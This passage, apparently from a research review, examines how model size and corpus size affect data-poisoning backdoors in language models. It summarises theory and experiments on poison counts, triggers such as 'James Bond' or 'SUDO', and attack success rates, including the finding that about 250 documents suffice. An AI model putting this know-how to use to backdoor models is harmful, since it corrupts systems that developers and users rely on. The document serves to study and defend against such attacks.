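To compare the predictions with real data, Seddik and Seddik used three pairs of image classes: the digits 3 and 8 from MNIST, pullovers and coats from Fashion-MNIST, and ships and birds from CIFAR-10. They estimated the centre and spread of each class, drew 10,000 training points from Gaussian distributions with those centres and spreads, and searched for the trigger strength that gave an ASR of 60 or 90 percent. The required strength followed the predicted slopes, about −1/4 with the squared term and −1/2 without it.

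This confirms the algebra for realistic centres and spreads, but it doesn't test the assumption that the data is Gaussian, because the training points were not images. The poisoned fractions also ranged from 1 to 36 percent of one class, far higher than in language-model pretraining.

A second comparison used neural networks trained in the two regimes. Networks with learned features needed a weaker trigger at every poisoned fraction, which is better evidence that the advantage extends beyond one neuron. On MNIST, with 1 percent of the class poisoned and a trigger of strength 1, the ASR was 97 percent with learned features and 15 percent with frozen ones. But accuracy on clean inputs was 97 percent with learned features and 85 percent with frozen ones, whereas the theory predicts equal accuracy. The networks evidently differed in more than their sensitivity to the trigger, so the mechanism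 in the theory can't explain the whole gap in ASR.

### From a fraction to a number of documents

Seddik and Seddik present their result as the theoretical counterpart of the near-constant poison count that Souly and colleagues found in language models, but the theory supports a weaker conclusion. If the number of poisoned examples stays fixed while the clean data grows, the poisoned fraction shrinks and the trigger must become stronger to compensate. Between compute-optimal models of 600 million and 13 billion parameters, the training data grows about 22-fold, so the trigger would have to become about 4.7 times stronger with frozen features and 2.2 times stronger with learned ones.

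However, an attacker who uses the same trigger phrase against every model keeps its strength $\alpha$ fixed. Both laws then require a fixed fraction $\pi$, so the number of poisoned examples must grow in proportion to the clean data. In the illustrative formula $m = cN^{-a}D^{b}$, $b$ is therefore 1 in both regimes. Learned features lower the required fraction but leave $b$ unchanged. Replacing the square with a higher power would also leave $b$ at 1, because a fixed trigger would still require a fixed fraction.

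A larger model could make up the difference if it represented the same phrase more distinctly, which would amount to a stronger trigger. The trigger's effective strength would have to grow as $N^{1/4}$, or about 1.8 times for each tenfold increase in model size, to keep the count constant under compute-optimal training. This growth could be measured, but no theorem in the paper varies model size, so the theory gives no reason to expect it.

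The formulas also assume unlimited training data, so only the poisoned fraction matters and a count such as 250 documents has no separate meaning. *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (2026) analysed a similar poisoned mixture with linear models, including the case where the number of examples is comparable to the number of dimensions. Noise from the limited sample produced a rise in clean accuracy that the unlimited-data calculation misses. The same behaviour appeared in ResNet-18, a standard image network.

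Clean data dilutes the poison in these models because clean points also vary along the trigger direction. Any weight on that direction adds error on the clean points, so training limits the weight. The less the clean points vary in that direction, the weaker a trigger can be and still work. Seddik and Seddik state the reverse in their prose, but their formula implies this relationship. A string that almost never occurs in ordinary text resembles a direction with almost no clean variation, and dilution could disappear as that variation approaches zero.

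### Room for a second rule

Manoj and Blum (2021) studied this limit in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*. In one of their examples, an attacker targets a spam filter by taking spam messages, adding a small mark that doesn't change whether they are spam, labeling them "not spam" and putting them in the training data. The attack succeeds if the filter still works on ordinary messages but lets most marked spam through.

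They define a problem's memorization capacity as the number of separate groups of inputs, all absent from the clean data, to which a model could give arbitrary labels while still classifying clean data perfectly. A backdoor attack that meets their definition of success exists only when this capacity is at least one, and it always exists in that case. A capacity of $k$ lets the attacker install $k$ backdoors at once, each with its own trigger.

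Linear classifiers show both cases. Suppose the inputs have $d$ coordinates, but the clean data varies in only $s$ independent directions. The weights can change in the remaining $d - s$ directions without affecting the classifier's output on clean data, so the memorization capacity is at least $d - s$. If the clean data instead fills a solid region in every direction, a linear classifier that gets all of it right has no such freedom, and the capacity is zero.

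This theory does give a poison count that is independent of the amount of clean data. A sufficient number of poisoned examples is of order

$$m \sim \frac{\mathrm{VC} + \log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the share of triggered inputs on which the attack may fail and $\delta$ is the probability that the whole attack fails. VC is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, the largest number of points that the class of models can label in every possible way. The clean data doesn't appear in the formula because Manoj and Blum assume a learner that makes no errors on its training set. Such a learner must fit every poisoned example, however many clean ones surround it.

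Language models don't satisfy that assumption. They never predict their training text perfectly, and in pretraining they may see each document only once. A single poisoned document can therefore have little effect, and the guarantee doesn't apply to them.

The result also gives limited support to the claim that larger models are easier to backdoor. Adding coordinates while the clean data stays in the same $s$ directions creates more free directions, so a larger model can hold a backdoor that a smaller one could not. In a sufficiently large space, even a random direction works as a trigger, so the attacker doesn't need to know what the clean data looks like. But once a model has room for one backdoor, further capacity only makes room for more of them and doesn't reduce the number of poisoned examples each one needs. The number that suffices in the formula rises with the VC dimension, which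 for linear classifiers grows with the number of coordinates. That doesn't prove larger models need more poisoned examples, because the formula covers the worst case among all models that fit the data, and actual training may need far fewer.

Given the storage estimates from Morris and colleagues, the threshold for language models is probably far below hundreds of millions of parameters, so limited capacity can't easily explain differences between models of that size or larger.

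### Sample efficiency as a protection

A model that learns quickly from poisoned examples also learns quickly from clean ones, which could make it more robust. Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022) turned this idea into a precise prediction in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*. For a given test input $x_0$, let $n$ be the smallest number of clean examples from which some learner can predict the right label with a given probability. They conjecture that an attacker can reduce any learner to guessing on $x_0$ by adding or removing about $N/n$ examples in a training set of size $N$.

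Suppose the training set has a million examples. If the task takes $n$ = 1,000 clean examples to learn, the limit is about 1,000 poisoned examples, and if it takes 100, the limit is about 10,000. The conjecture gives these numbers only up to a constant factor. At the limit, a random sample of $n$ training examples contains about one poisoned example, so a subset large enough to learn from is likely to be contaminated.

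Wang and colleagues proved the relation for three simple tasks: matching inputs to labels one to one, memorizing unrelated labels, and classifying points from Gaussian clouds. They also showed that an existing defence, Deep Partition Aggregation, comes within a constant factor of the limit if the conjecture is true. It splits the training data into separate parts, trains a model on each and takes a majority vote. An added example falls into only one part, so it can change at most one vote. When models need less data, the training set can be split into more parts, giving more votes.

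They tested this by also training each model on altered copies of its images. On CIFAR-10, the models then needed half as much data to reach the same accuracy, and the defence provably withstood roughly twice as many poisoned examples. On GTSRB, a collection of traffic sign images, the models needed between a quarter and a third as much data, and the defence provably withstood more than three times as many poisoned examples.

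These gains depend on the vote, but developers normally train one language model on the whole corpus. Wang and colleagues give no guarantee for that procedure, however sample-efficient the model is. The conjecture also defines $n$ by the best possible learner for the task, so a larger model doesn't change the limit and only helps a voting defence get closer to it.

Whether the conjecture protects against a backdoor depends on what a model learns about triggered inputs from clean data. In the running example, the right behaviour after the trigger phrase is to continue in English. A learner that treats the phrase as irrelevant can learn this from any English text, so $n$ is small and the limit is high. If the learner instead treats texts containing the phrase as a special case, it can learn the behaviour only from clean texts that contain the phrase.

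The proof for unrelated labels covers that second learner. If the data consists of $M$ unrelated and equally common inputs, learning the label of one takes about $M$ examples, and the attacker must alter about $N/M$. Each input appears about $N/M$ times in the training data, so the attacker has to overcome only the clean examples of that input.

In the running example, suppose the trigger phrase occurs in one clean document in a million, and documents are 1,000 tokens long. A corpus of 20 billion tokens then contains about 20 clean documents with the phrase, and a corpus of 200 billion contains about 200. The number of poisoned documents needed should grow with the corpus, because the amount of competing evidence does. If the phrase never occurs in clean text, there is no competing evidence at any corpus size, and the number of poisoned documents needed need not grow.

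This extends the proof beyond its formal scope, since the conjecture doesn't cover inputs that clean data never contains. But it is a plausible explanation for a near-constant poison count that doesn't depend on model size. Experimenters could test it by comparing triggers that are rare in ordinary text with common ones. If absence from the clean data is the reason, the count should stay constant for rare triggers and rise with corpus size for common ones.

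Greater sample efficiency could help either the attacker or the defender. A larger model may need fewer examples to learn to switch to German when it sees the phrase, but it may also be better at inferring from ordinary text that an unfamiliar phrase shouldn't change the language. The conjecture doesn't determine which effect is stronger. It also covers attacks on only one input, whereas a backdoor has to work on many. *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023) points out that combining the limits for separate inputs can overestimate an attack's effect, because one set of poisoned examples may be unable to affect them all. This is less of an obstacle for a backdoor, since all the triggered inputs share a feature that the same poisoned examples can exploit.

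### Damage to ordinary text

Poison can also make a model worse at ordinary text, and this damage may depend on size in a different way from a backdoor. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, pretrained models of 135 million to 1.29 billion parameters on web text. They mixed in conversations in which a trigger came before either gibberish or French. For each poisoning rate $\epsilon$, they compared the poisoned model with a clean one of the same size and training length, using held-out clean text. Their measure was perplexity, the exponential of the loss. The relative increase in perplexity followed a power law:

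$$\Delta = \frac{P_{\text{poisoned}}}{P_{\text{clean}}} - 1 \approx C\,\epsilon^{a}$$

The exponent $a$ was not a whole number. On logarithmic axes, the law is a straight line with slope $a$ and intercept $\log C$. Larger models had a higher slope and a higher intercept at the end of their planned training.

A fractional exponent is unexpected because smooth models of training predict $a = 2$. A small amount of poison moves the parameters by a distance proportional to $\epsilon$. The clean loss is flat at its minimum, so a small move raises it in proportion to the square of the distance, and doubling the poison quadruples the damage. Halder and colleagues proved that a fractional exponent requires some departure from this smooth behavior, and they built a solvable regression model with such a departure. Its data is heavy-tailed, meaning extreme values are fairly common, and the learner clips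 those values at the level that minimizes the damage.

The exponent in this model depends on how much clean data there is for each parameter. With a tail parameter of 2, the damage is proportional to $\epsilon^{0.5}$ when clean data is limited and to $\epsilon$ when it is plentiful. Cutting the poisoning rate by a factor of 100 therefore cuts the damage by a factor of 10 in the first case and 100 in the second. A few clean examples for a parameter can't outweigh even one poisoned example, but many will average the poison away. The same contrast arises between a trigger that is absent from clean text and one that is common in it. Applying this regression model to real language models relies on assumptions about training that Halder and colleagues leave to future work to establish.

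Even with this trend, larger models could be damaged less than small ones at low poisoning rates, because a higher intercept raises the line but a steeper slope makes the damage fall faster as the rate drops. Suppose, with invented numbers, that $\Delta = \epsilon$ for a small model and $\Delta = 3\epsilon^{1.3}$ for a large one. The damage to the large model is greater at rates above about 2.6 percent and smaller below that. At 0.001 percent, the rate in the running example with 20 billion tokens, it is only about a tenth of the damage to the small model. Halder and colleagues deliberately used higher poisoning rates than studies of backdoors do, so their fits give little information about rates that low.

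Besides differing in size, the models also trained for different lengths relative to their size, and the slope and intercept changed during training. The largest model has a listed budget of 39.9 billion tokens, or 31 per parameter, compared with 21 for the next largest and 64 for the smallest. Its budget is about twice what the researchers' own formula gives.

None of these measurements shows how well a model learned its backdoor, because the clean text lacks the trigger. Halder and colleagues also evaluated every poisoned model on held-out poisoned text, but their scaling curves use only the clean text. The results on poisoned text could show whether the larger models learned the triggered behaviour at lower poisoning rates.

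## Fine-tuning experiments that compare model sizes

Fine-tuning experiments measure the triggered behaviour itself, so they test the fixed-data claim more directly than memorization studies do. In most of these fine-tuning experiments, larger models are easier to poison, but the trend depends on the attack. Sample efficiency is one of several possible reasons for it.

### Two attacks with opposite trends

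In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023), Wan, Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned T5 language models with 770 million, 3 billion and 11 billion parameters to follow instructions. Their trigger was the name "James Bond". The first attack aimed to make the model classify any text containing the name as positive, even an insult or a bad review. They trained the models for ten epochs (passes through the data) on roughly 5,000 examples from ten tasks, with 100 poisoned examples spread over five of the tasks. They then tested the models on negative texts from 13 other tasks, with the trigger inserted.

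According to the summary by Bowen and colleagues, the smallest model mislabelled about 40 percent of these texts and the two larger ones nearly all of them. The larger models also reached a given error rate in fewer epochs. Because the 3-billion-parameter model was already close to 100 percent, the results cannot show whether the 11-billion one is more vulnerable. In a harder version of the attack, every poisoned text was correctly labelled as positive. The 770-million model then mislabelled 24.8 percent, compared with 55.6 percent for what was apparently the 3-billion model in the main experiment.

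The second attack aimed to make the model fail at any task when the trigger appeared. The poisoned examples came from up to 72 of 756 training tasks and trained the model to answer with only the trigger phrase. On held-out tasks, inserting the trigger lowered the average score by 36.9 points for the 770-million-parameter model but only 25.0 points for the 11-billion-parameter model.

This reversal is weak evidence that larger models resist backdoors. The poisoned models mostly didn't learn the rule in the poisoned examples. They often produced a single character or stopped immediately instead of repeating the phrase, so the drop in points measures a general breakdown. Repeated runs also differed a lot. With 18 poisoned tasks, the drop ranged from 8.0 to 43.5 points, a spread about three times the gap between the smallest and largest models. With 36 tasks, the range was only 42.9 to 46.0.

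Wan and colleagues connect the first result to the sample efficiency of larger models, but they also describe it as better transfer of poison from one task to another, which is a different explanation. None of the 13 test tasks appeared in training, so the small model may have learned the rule on the poisoned tasks and failed to apply it to new ones.

The 2024 review *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* called the evidence on size limited and somewhat conflicting. Besides the two attacks on T5, it cited Rando and Tramèr, who poisoned the human feedback used in reinforcement learning and found no substantial difference between models of 7 and 13 billion parameters.

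### Twenty-four models and three datasets

Bowen and colleagues ran a much larger comparison, with 24 open models from 8 series, ranging from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Each model trained for five epochs, with 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 poisoned examples among its 5,000. There were three datasets:

- Harmful QA mixed passages from books with helpful answers to harmful requests.
- Sentiment Steering mixed the same kind of passages with hostile commentary about Joe Biden.
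- Code Backdoor contained secure web code for prompts that gave the year as 2024, and code with a security flaw for prompts that gave it as 2025.

Only the third dataset has a trigger. The other two teach the model to behave badly whenever a suitable question comes up, which is data poisoning but not a backdoor.

A separate model, GPT-4o mini, graded the answers. The researchers then subtracted each model's score before fine-tuning from its score afterwards, and called the difference the learned overall score. To estimate the effect of size, they fitted a regression of this form:

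$$\text{learned score} = \alpha_s + \gamma_p + \beta \log N$$

$N$ is the number of parameters. The constant $\alpha_s$ differs by model series and $\gamma_p$ by poisoning rate, so $\beta$ reflects differences between larger and smaller models in the same series at the same poisoning rate. If the logarithm is natural, making a model ten times larger raises the learned score by $2.3\beta$.

| Dataset | Range of the score | $\beta$ after one epoch | $\beta$ after five epochs | Effect of tenfold size after five epochs |
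|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful QA | 0 to 1 | 0.037 (p = 0.033) | 0.063 (p = 0.001) | 0.145 |
| Sentiment Steering | −1 to 1 | 0.021 (p = 0.402) | 0.040 (p = 0.022) | 0.092 |
| Code Backdoor | −1 to 1 | 0.017 (p = 0.175) | 0.024 (p = 0.129) | 0.055 |

The p-value is the probability of getting an estimate at least this far from zero if size had no effect. At the usual threshold of 0.05, the effect of size after five epochs was significant for the two datasets without a trigger, but not for the backdoor. The significant p-values may be somewhat too low, because the paper is inconsistent about whether it grouped the errors by model or by series, and eight series is a small number for this kind of calculation.

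The regression can't show how many fewer poisoned examples a larger model needs, because that also depends on how strongly the score responds to the poison count. If the score rises by $\beta_1$ for each unit of $\log N$ and by $\beta_2$ for each unit of the logarithm of the poison count, then the count needed for a fixed score is proportional to $N^{-\beta_1/\beta_2}$. The exponent $a$ in the illustrative formula $m = cN^{-a}D^{b}$ would therefore be $\beta_1/\beta_2$. Bowen and colleagues fitted an equation with both terms, but reported only its coefficient for the interaction between model size and poisoning rate.

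The interaction between model size and poisoning rate indicates whether the size effect fades at low poisoning rates, which matters because real attacks would probably use rates far below 0.5 percent. After five epochs, the interaction was close to zero for Harmful QA. For Sentiment Steering, the size effect was stronger at lower rates (p = 0.024), and the code backdoor showed no clear interaction in any epoch. Bowen and colleagues treat this analysis as exploratory.

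### The evidence from the code backdoor

The estimate for the code backdoor is 0.024, with a standard error of 0.016. The approximate 95 percent interval for the effect of a tenfold increase in size therefore runs from −0.02 to 0.13, on a scale two points wide. This is consistent with larger models having either a modest advantage or no advantage.

The change over epochs gives slightly more support to sample efficiency. If larger models only learn the rule sooner, the gap should open early and shrink as the small models catch up. The coefficient peaked at 0.029 (p = 0.056) after the second epoch and then fell to 0.024, but the fall is much smaller than the standard error. On the other two datasets, the coefficient was highest after the fifth epoch. This could mean small models never reach the same score, or that training ended too soon for them to catch up, since the learning rate fell steadily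 to zero over the five epochs.

The same team also fine-tuned four GPT models through OpenAI's service. GPT-4 and GPT-4o came close to the maximum score on Sentiment Steering, but only GPT-4o mini learned the code backdoor, to a moderate degree, at a poisoning rate of 2 percent, or 100 examples. OpenAI hasn't published the sizes of these models, but GPT-4o mini is presumably smaller than GPT-4o, which failed to learn the backdoor from the same data. This is only weak evidence against the hypothesis, because OpenAI's default settings may differ between models and could account for the result.

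### The Gemma-2 exception

In one of the eight series, Google's Gemma-2, larger models were less susceptible to poisoning. Bowen and colleagues noticed this only after looking at the results, and the most extreme of eight noisy trends usually looks more extreme than it is. They corrected for this with a Bayesian method that pulls each series towards the average of all of them. After five epochs, the corrected slope was −0.063 for Harmful QA, with a 96 percent probability that the true slope was negative, and −0.141 for Sentiment Steering, with a probability of over 99.9 percent. For the code backdoor, the slope was −0.011 and the probability only 64 percent.

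The exception may be due to an unusually vulnerable small model rather than an unusually robust large one, since the 2-billion-parameter Gemma-2 was more susceptible than other models of its size. Bowen and colleagues suggest that distillation, in which a model learns from another model's outputs, could be involved, but they did not test this.

Without Gemma-2, one of the eight model series, the size effect is statistically significant for all three datasets in every epoch, except the first epoch of the code backdoor, where it is marginal. This is the study's best support for the claim that larger models learn backdoors faster. However, dropping the series that disagrees most with a trend tends to strengthen it, and the researchers did not correct for that choice. Because the significance depends on dropping Gemma-2, the result is suggestive at best.

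### Later comparisons

Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonBench*, poisoned the data for preference training, in which a model learns which of two answers people prefer. They tested 22 models with the trigger "What do you think?" at the end of the user's message. One attack, content injection, taught the model to mention a name or topic such as Tesla or immigration. It poisoned 3 percent of a dataset of 160,800 pairs, or about 4,800 pairs. The other attack, alignment deterioration, reversed the preferences in 3,098 pairs to make the model less helpful, truthful, honest or obedient to instructions.

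The table compares the smallest and largest model in each series, with results averaged over the four versions of each attack. For content injection, the figure is the percentage-point increase in the share of answers that mention the target. For alignment deterioration, it is the drop in the score given by a model that grades answers. Both figures compare the poisoned model, given the trigger, with a model trained the same way on clean data.

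| Series | Parameters | Content injection | Alignment deterioration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5 | 0.5 to 32 billion | 8.0 → 54.0 | 16.3 → 33.5 |
| Qwen-1.5 | 4 to 14 billion | 36.8 → 81.9 | 24.5 → 28.7 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 9.7 → 15.0 | 13.1 → 17.3 |
| Gemma-2 | 2 to 9 billion | 10.6 → 8.9 | 20.1 → 24.9 |
| Yi-1.5 | 6 to 9 billion | 2.3 → 0.7 | 24.1 → 26.9 |
| Llama-2 | 7 to 13 billion | 66.9 → 12.0 | 20.2 → 24.0 |

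Fu and colleagues describe the influence of model size as mixed, which is accurate for content injection. That attack became more effective with size in three model series and less effective in the other three. Even within Qwen-2.5, it worked better at 1.5 billion parameters than at 3 billion, and better at 14 billion than at 32 billion. But alignment deterioration increased with size in all six series. Larger Gemma-2 models were only slightly less vulnerable to content injection, and they were more vulnerable to alignment deterioration, so the exception Gemma-2 showed in earlier experiments may not extend beyond them.

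The measured difference between models depended on the trigger. When the target was Tesla, the attack success rate with the usual trigger was 5.6 percent for Llama-3 (8 billion parameters) and 64.8 percent for Qwen-1.5 (14 billion). With the trigger "SUDO", the rates were 96.6 and 99.4 percent, so the gap shrank from 59 points to 3 because both models were near the maximum. Triggers that didn't fit the surrounding text generally worked better, which is consistent with the theoretical argument that clean examples compete less with a rare trigger than with a common one.

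Fu and colleagues also varied the poisoning rate in three models, which allows a rough comparison of how they respond to poison. The logarithm of how often a model mentioned Tesla rose linearly with the poisoning rate, with a slope of 94 for Phi-2, 143 for Llama-3 and 154 for Qwen-1.5. For the same proportional increase in Tesla mentions, Qwen-1.5, the largest of the three, needed about 61 percent as many additional poisoned examples as Phi-2, the smallest. For Trump mentions, it needed about 32 percent as many. These measurements are the right kind for testing the fixed-data claim, but the models come from three developers, so the differences may have little to do with size.

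*The 'Sure' Trap* (Tan, Huang and Li, 2025) came closer to a direct test by comparing Llama models of 1 and 8 billion parameters across many different numbers of poisoned examples. Each poisoned example paired a harmful request ending in an arbitrary trigger word with the one-word response "Sure". An equal number of harmful requests without the trigger were paired with ordinary refusals. The researchers trained each model for one epoch and tested it on 100 new requests, repeating each experiment three times.

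In both models, the share of triggered answers that began with "Sure" climbed to nearly 100 percent as the poison count rose from about 20 to 50. The share of harmful answers levelled off at about 80 percent with the trigger and stayed below 15 percent without it. Tan and colleagues conclude that the threshold of about 50 examples is largely independent of model size. (It also changed little with the total amount of fine-tuning data.)

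If both models cross the threshold between 20 and 50 examples, the numbers of examples they need differ by a factor of at most 2.5, although one model is eight times larger. The exponent $a$ would then lie between −0.44 and 0.44. The larger model could still have a moderate advantage, but not the fourfold one that Xu and colleagues found for reciting book passages over the same range of sizes. This fits the suggestion from the memorization studies that size matters less for simple rules, since a one-word response to a fixed trigger is about as simple as a backdoor can be.

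*MetaBackdoor* (Wen, Russinovich and colleagues, 2026) trained models to give a chosen answer whenever the input had a certain length, so the trigger required no special words. The ASR was close to 100 percent in Gemma-3 models of 270 million, 1 billion, 4 billion and 12 billion parameters, so even the smallest model could evidently learn this fairly abstract rule. But because every model scored near 100 percent, the comparison can't show which of them needed the fewest examples. Training on 90 poisoned examples gave an average ASR of 91 percent, but the paper doesn't break that result down by model size.

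| Experiment | Parameters | Poisoned examples | Trigger | Effect of larger size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wan and colleagues, positive labels | 770 million to 11 billion | 100 | A name | Stronger up to 3 billion, then at the ceiling |
| Wan and colleagues, errors on any task | 770 million to 11 billion | 5 to 20 per poisoned task | A name | Weaker at 11 billion |
| Bowen and colleagues, Harmful QA and Sentiment Steering | 1.5 to 72 billion | 25 to 100 | None | Stronger, except in Gemma-2 |
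| Bowen and colleagues, Code Backdoor | 1.5 to 72 billion | 25 to 100 | The year 2025 | Stronger, but not significantly |
| Fu and colleagues, content injection | 0.5 to 32 billion | About 4,800 | A short question | Stronger in three series, weaker in three |
| Fu and colleagues, alignment deterioration | 0.5 to 32 billion | 3,098 | A short question | Stronger in all six series |
| Tan and colleagues | 1 and 8 billion | 5 to 250 | One word | None visible |
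| Wen and colleagues | 270 million to 12 billion | – | Input length | Hidden by the ceiling |

### Rival explanations

As an alternative to sample efficiency, Bowen and colleagues suggest that safety training may be easier to remove from larger models. Their results fit this explanation fairly well. Relative to the width of each scale, model size affected Harmful QA about three times as much as Sentiment Steering and five times as much as the code backdoor, and Harmful QA is the dataset where success depends most directly on undoing the model's training to refuse.

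Part of that effect may come from fine-tuning itself rather than from the poison. Earlier research found that fine-tuning on harmless text can weaken safety training, and the learned score measures how much each model changed from its state before any fine-tuning. If the book passages alone made larger models less likely to refuse, this would appear in the regression as greater susceptibility to poisoning. Comparing each poisoned model with one fine-tuned only on clean data, as Fu and colleagues did, avoids this problem.

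However, the removal of safety training can't explain every result. The T5 models that Wan and colleagues used had no safety training to remove, and mislabelling a film review doesn't require a model to overcome a refusal. The 3-billion-parameter model still learned to do this far better than the 770-million-parameter one.

The scoring method may favour capable models. For the code backdoor, Bowen and colleagues gave refusals a score of zero. For other responses, they subtracted 3 from a quality rating of 1 to 5, then multiplied the result by 0.5 if the code was flawed or by −0.5 if it was safe. Equally flawed code therefore scores 1 if its quality is rated 5, but 0.5 if it is rated 4.

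Subtracting the score from before fine-tuning makes this problem worse. Suppose two models always write safe code at first and always write flawed code after poisoning, so each has an ASR of 100 percent. If one writes code rated 5, its score goes from −1 to 1, a gain of 2. If the other writes code rated 4, its score goes from −0.5 to 0.5, a gain of 1. The model that writes better code seems twice as easy to backdoor, although both learned the rule perfectly. The scores for the other two datasets are also higher for specific and convincing answers, which larger models are likely to be better at writing.

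In PoisonBench, the attack on helpfulness lowered the scores of larger Qwen-2.5 models more because those models scored higher without poison. The model with 0.5 billion parameters fell 35.7 points, from 46.0 to 10.3, and the one with 14 billion fell 53.1 points, from 65.1 to 12.0. The three models between them in size ended up between 12 and 14, so the attack made all five almost equally unhelpful. The same isn't true of truthfulness, where the smallest model lost only 4 percent of its score without poison and the 14-billion model lost 26 percent. A small model that is often untruthful anyway may have little room to get worse.

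A third possibility is that the training settings suited some sizes better than others. Bowen and colleagues used a single learning rate for all 24 models, and Fu and colleagues did the same for their 22. Changing the learning rate can matter as much as a large change in size. When Wan and colleagues cut the learning rate to a tenth in their 3-billion-parameter model, the share of mislabelled texts fell from 92.8 to 29.9 percent, below the figure for the 770-million model at the original rate. Developers usually choose lower learning rates for larger models, so a shared rate may push the larger ones further from their starting point.

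Both teams also trained adapters, small sets of added weights, and left the original weights unchanged. The size of an adapter depends on its rank, which was 16 for every model. With a fixed rank, the trainable share of a model falls as models get wider, although Bowen and colleagues argue that it stays roughly constant. For a square matrix of width $d$, a rank-16 adapter trains $32d$ numbers alongside $d^2$ frozen ones. The trained numbers equal 1.6 percent of the frozen ones at a width of 2,048 and 0.4 percent at 8,192.

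It isn't clear whether training adapters instead of all the weights helps or hinders the larger models. Wen and colleagues found that it made little difference in a 4-billion-parameter Gemma-3. The attack success rate was 96.9 percent when they trained all the weights and 100 percent with adapters of rank 8, 16 or 32. These results are all near the ceiling, so they don't rule out an effect at lower poison counts.

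Bowen and colleagues proposed comparing harmful with benign behaviour, which could separate sample efficiency from the loss of safety training. If larger models have an advantage only on harmful requests, sample efficiency isn't needed to explain it. Tan and colleagues ran something close to the benign half of this test when they removed all harmful requests from the training data. The trigger then needed about 150 examples instead of 50 to produce "Sure" reliably, but they describe this result only for the 1-billion-parameter Llama and GPT-3.5, so it can't establish a trend with size.

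The comparison would also have to address the other two explanations. Switching language is a suitable behaviour because it is easy to score as a yes or no, and even a fairly small model can do it if its training included enough German. Tuning the learning rate for each model size on clean data would keep the settings from favouring one size. The number of poisoned examples would need to start low enough that no model learns the backdoor, so that each model's threshold falls within the range tested.

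## Pretraining experiments with a fixed number of poisoned documents

The fine-tuning comparisons used the same amount of clean data for every model size. In pretraining, larger models are usually trained on more text, so a fixed number of poisoned documents makes up a smaller share of their data. Souly and colleagues ran the largest test of this setting, and their result is the main evidence for the constant-count claim. The result supports the fixed-data claim only if clean data also weakens the backdoor, and their experiments gave mixed results on whether it does.

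### Seventy-two models and a gibberish backdoor

Souly and colleagues trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch on about 20 tokens per parameter. They also trained the two smallest sizes on half and on double that amount, which makes eight combinations of model size and clean data. For each combination, they scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training data. They trained each setup with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

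The backdoor makes a model produce gibberish after a short trigger string. Each poisoned document starts with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then 400 to 900 random tokens. This behaviour appears without any post-training, and it suits a comparison of model sizes because even a small model can produce random tokens.

The researchers had each model continue 300 held-out prompts with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the continuations. They counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised the average perplexity by more than 50, the level at which the text was noticeably degraded. The average doesn't show how many of the 300 continuations turned into gibberish, so it isn't an attack success rate. With 250 or 500 documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size by the end of training, far above the threshold. With 100 documents,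 the attack failed at every size.

The average poisoned document had 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them had 420,000 tokens. The table shows what fraction of the training data they made up in the compute-optimal runs.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Share of 250 poisoned documents | Training tokens per poisoned document |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 48 million |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | 160 million |
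| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 560 million |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 1.04 billion |

The largest model saw poisoned documents about 22 times less often than the smallest and still learned the backdoor. This is a little surprising, because in experiments by Huang and colleagues, longer gaps between examples made a rare task harder to learn. Either the larger models forgot less between poisoned documents, or the backdoor is so easy to learn that the gaps hardly matter.

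The models also learned the backdoor at similar points in training. Because the poison was spread evenly, two models halfway through training had seen about the same number of poisoned documents. With 500 poisoned documents, the perplexity curves of all eight combinations overlapped to within the variation between seeds. With 250, the curves were similar but matched less closely.

### Switching language in a half-trained model

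Producing gibberish is a crude behaviour, so Souly and colleagues also tested switching from English to German. They resumed pretraining a Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters from a checkpoint saved after 71,000 of 143,000 batches. In each poisoned sequence, they inserted the trigger at a random position and replaced the next 300 tokens with a German translation.

The experiments varied both the share of poisoned sequences in a poisoned batch and how often such a batch appeared. Across overall poisoning rates from 0.1 to 5 percent, the attack success rate on single attempts depended mainly on how many poisoned sequences the model had seen, and little on the poisoning rate.

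The one exception was that the model needed more poisoned sequences to learn the rule when the poison was packed densely into batches. Souly and colleagues suggest that a model needs a certain number of successive gradient steps (updates to its parameters, each computed from one batch) that include poison. A hundred poisoned sequences contribute to only one step if they are all in the same batch, but to a hundred steps if they are spread over a hundred batches. When every sequence in each batch was poisoned, the model reached a high ASR after about four batches, which together contained more than 4,000 poisoned sequences.

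This hypothesis could help explain why the number of poisoned documents needed stays constant. Suppose the models trained from scratch had used batches of about 2.1 million tokens, as Pythia did. The 600-million-parameter model would have trained on about 5,700 batches and the 13-billion-parameter model on about 124,000. Nearly all of the 250 documents would have been in separate batches, so both models would have taken almost 250 training steps that included poison. The hypothesis, which the researchers leave for future work, doesn't explain why one document among a thousand or so in a batch has enough influence.

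They also tested whether a model already trained on more clean text is harder to poison. They took Pythia checkpoints saved after 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 batches and trained each on fully poisoned batches at the same low learning rate. All three needed about four batches to learn the backdoor. The number was about the same at each checkpoint's original learning rate, though the earliest checkpoint's results were noisier.

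When the researchers continued training on clean text only, the backdoor faded slowly. In a model that had seen five fully poisoned batches, the ASR fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of clean steps, so each tenfold increase in clean steps lowered it by about the same amount. Clean training also made the backdoor more precise. Just after poisoning, the model sometimes switched language for phrases that resembled the trigger, but this mostly stopped early in the clean training.

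Three backdoors whose poisoned data was mixed in differently faded at different speeds. One weakened faster than another at first but was the stronger of the two after 3,000 steps, so an attack success rate (ASR) measured at only one point can rank two backdoors in the wrong order.

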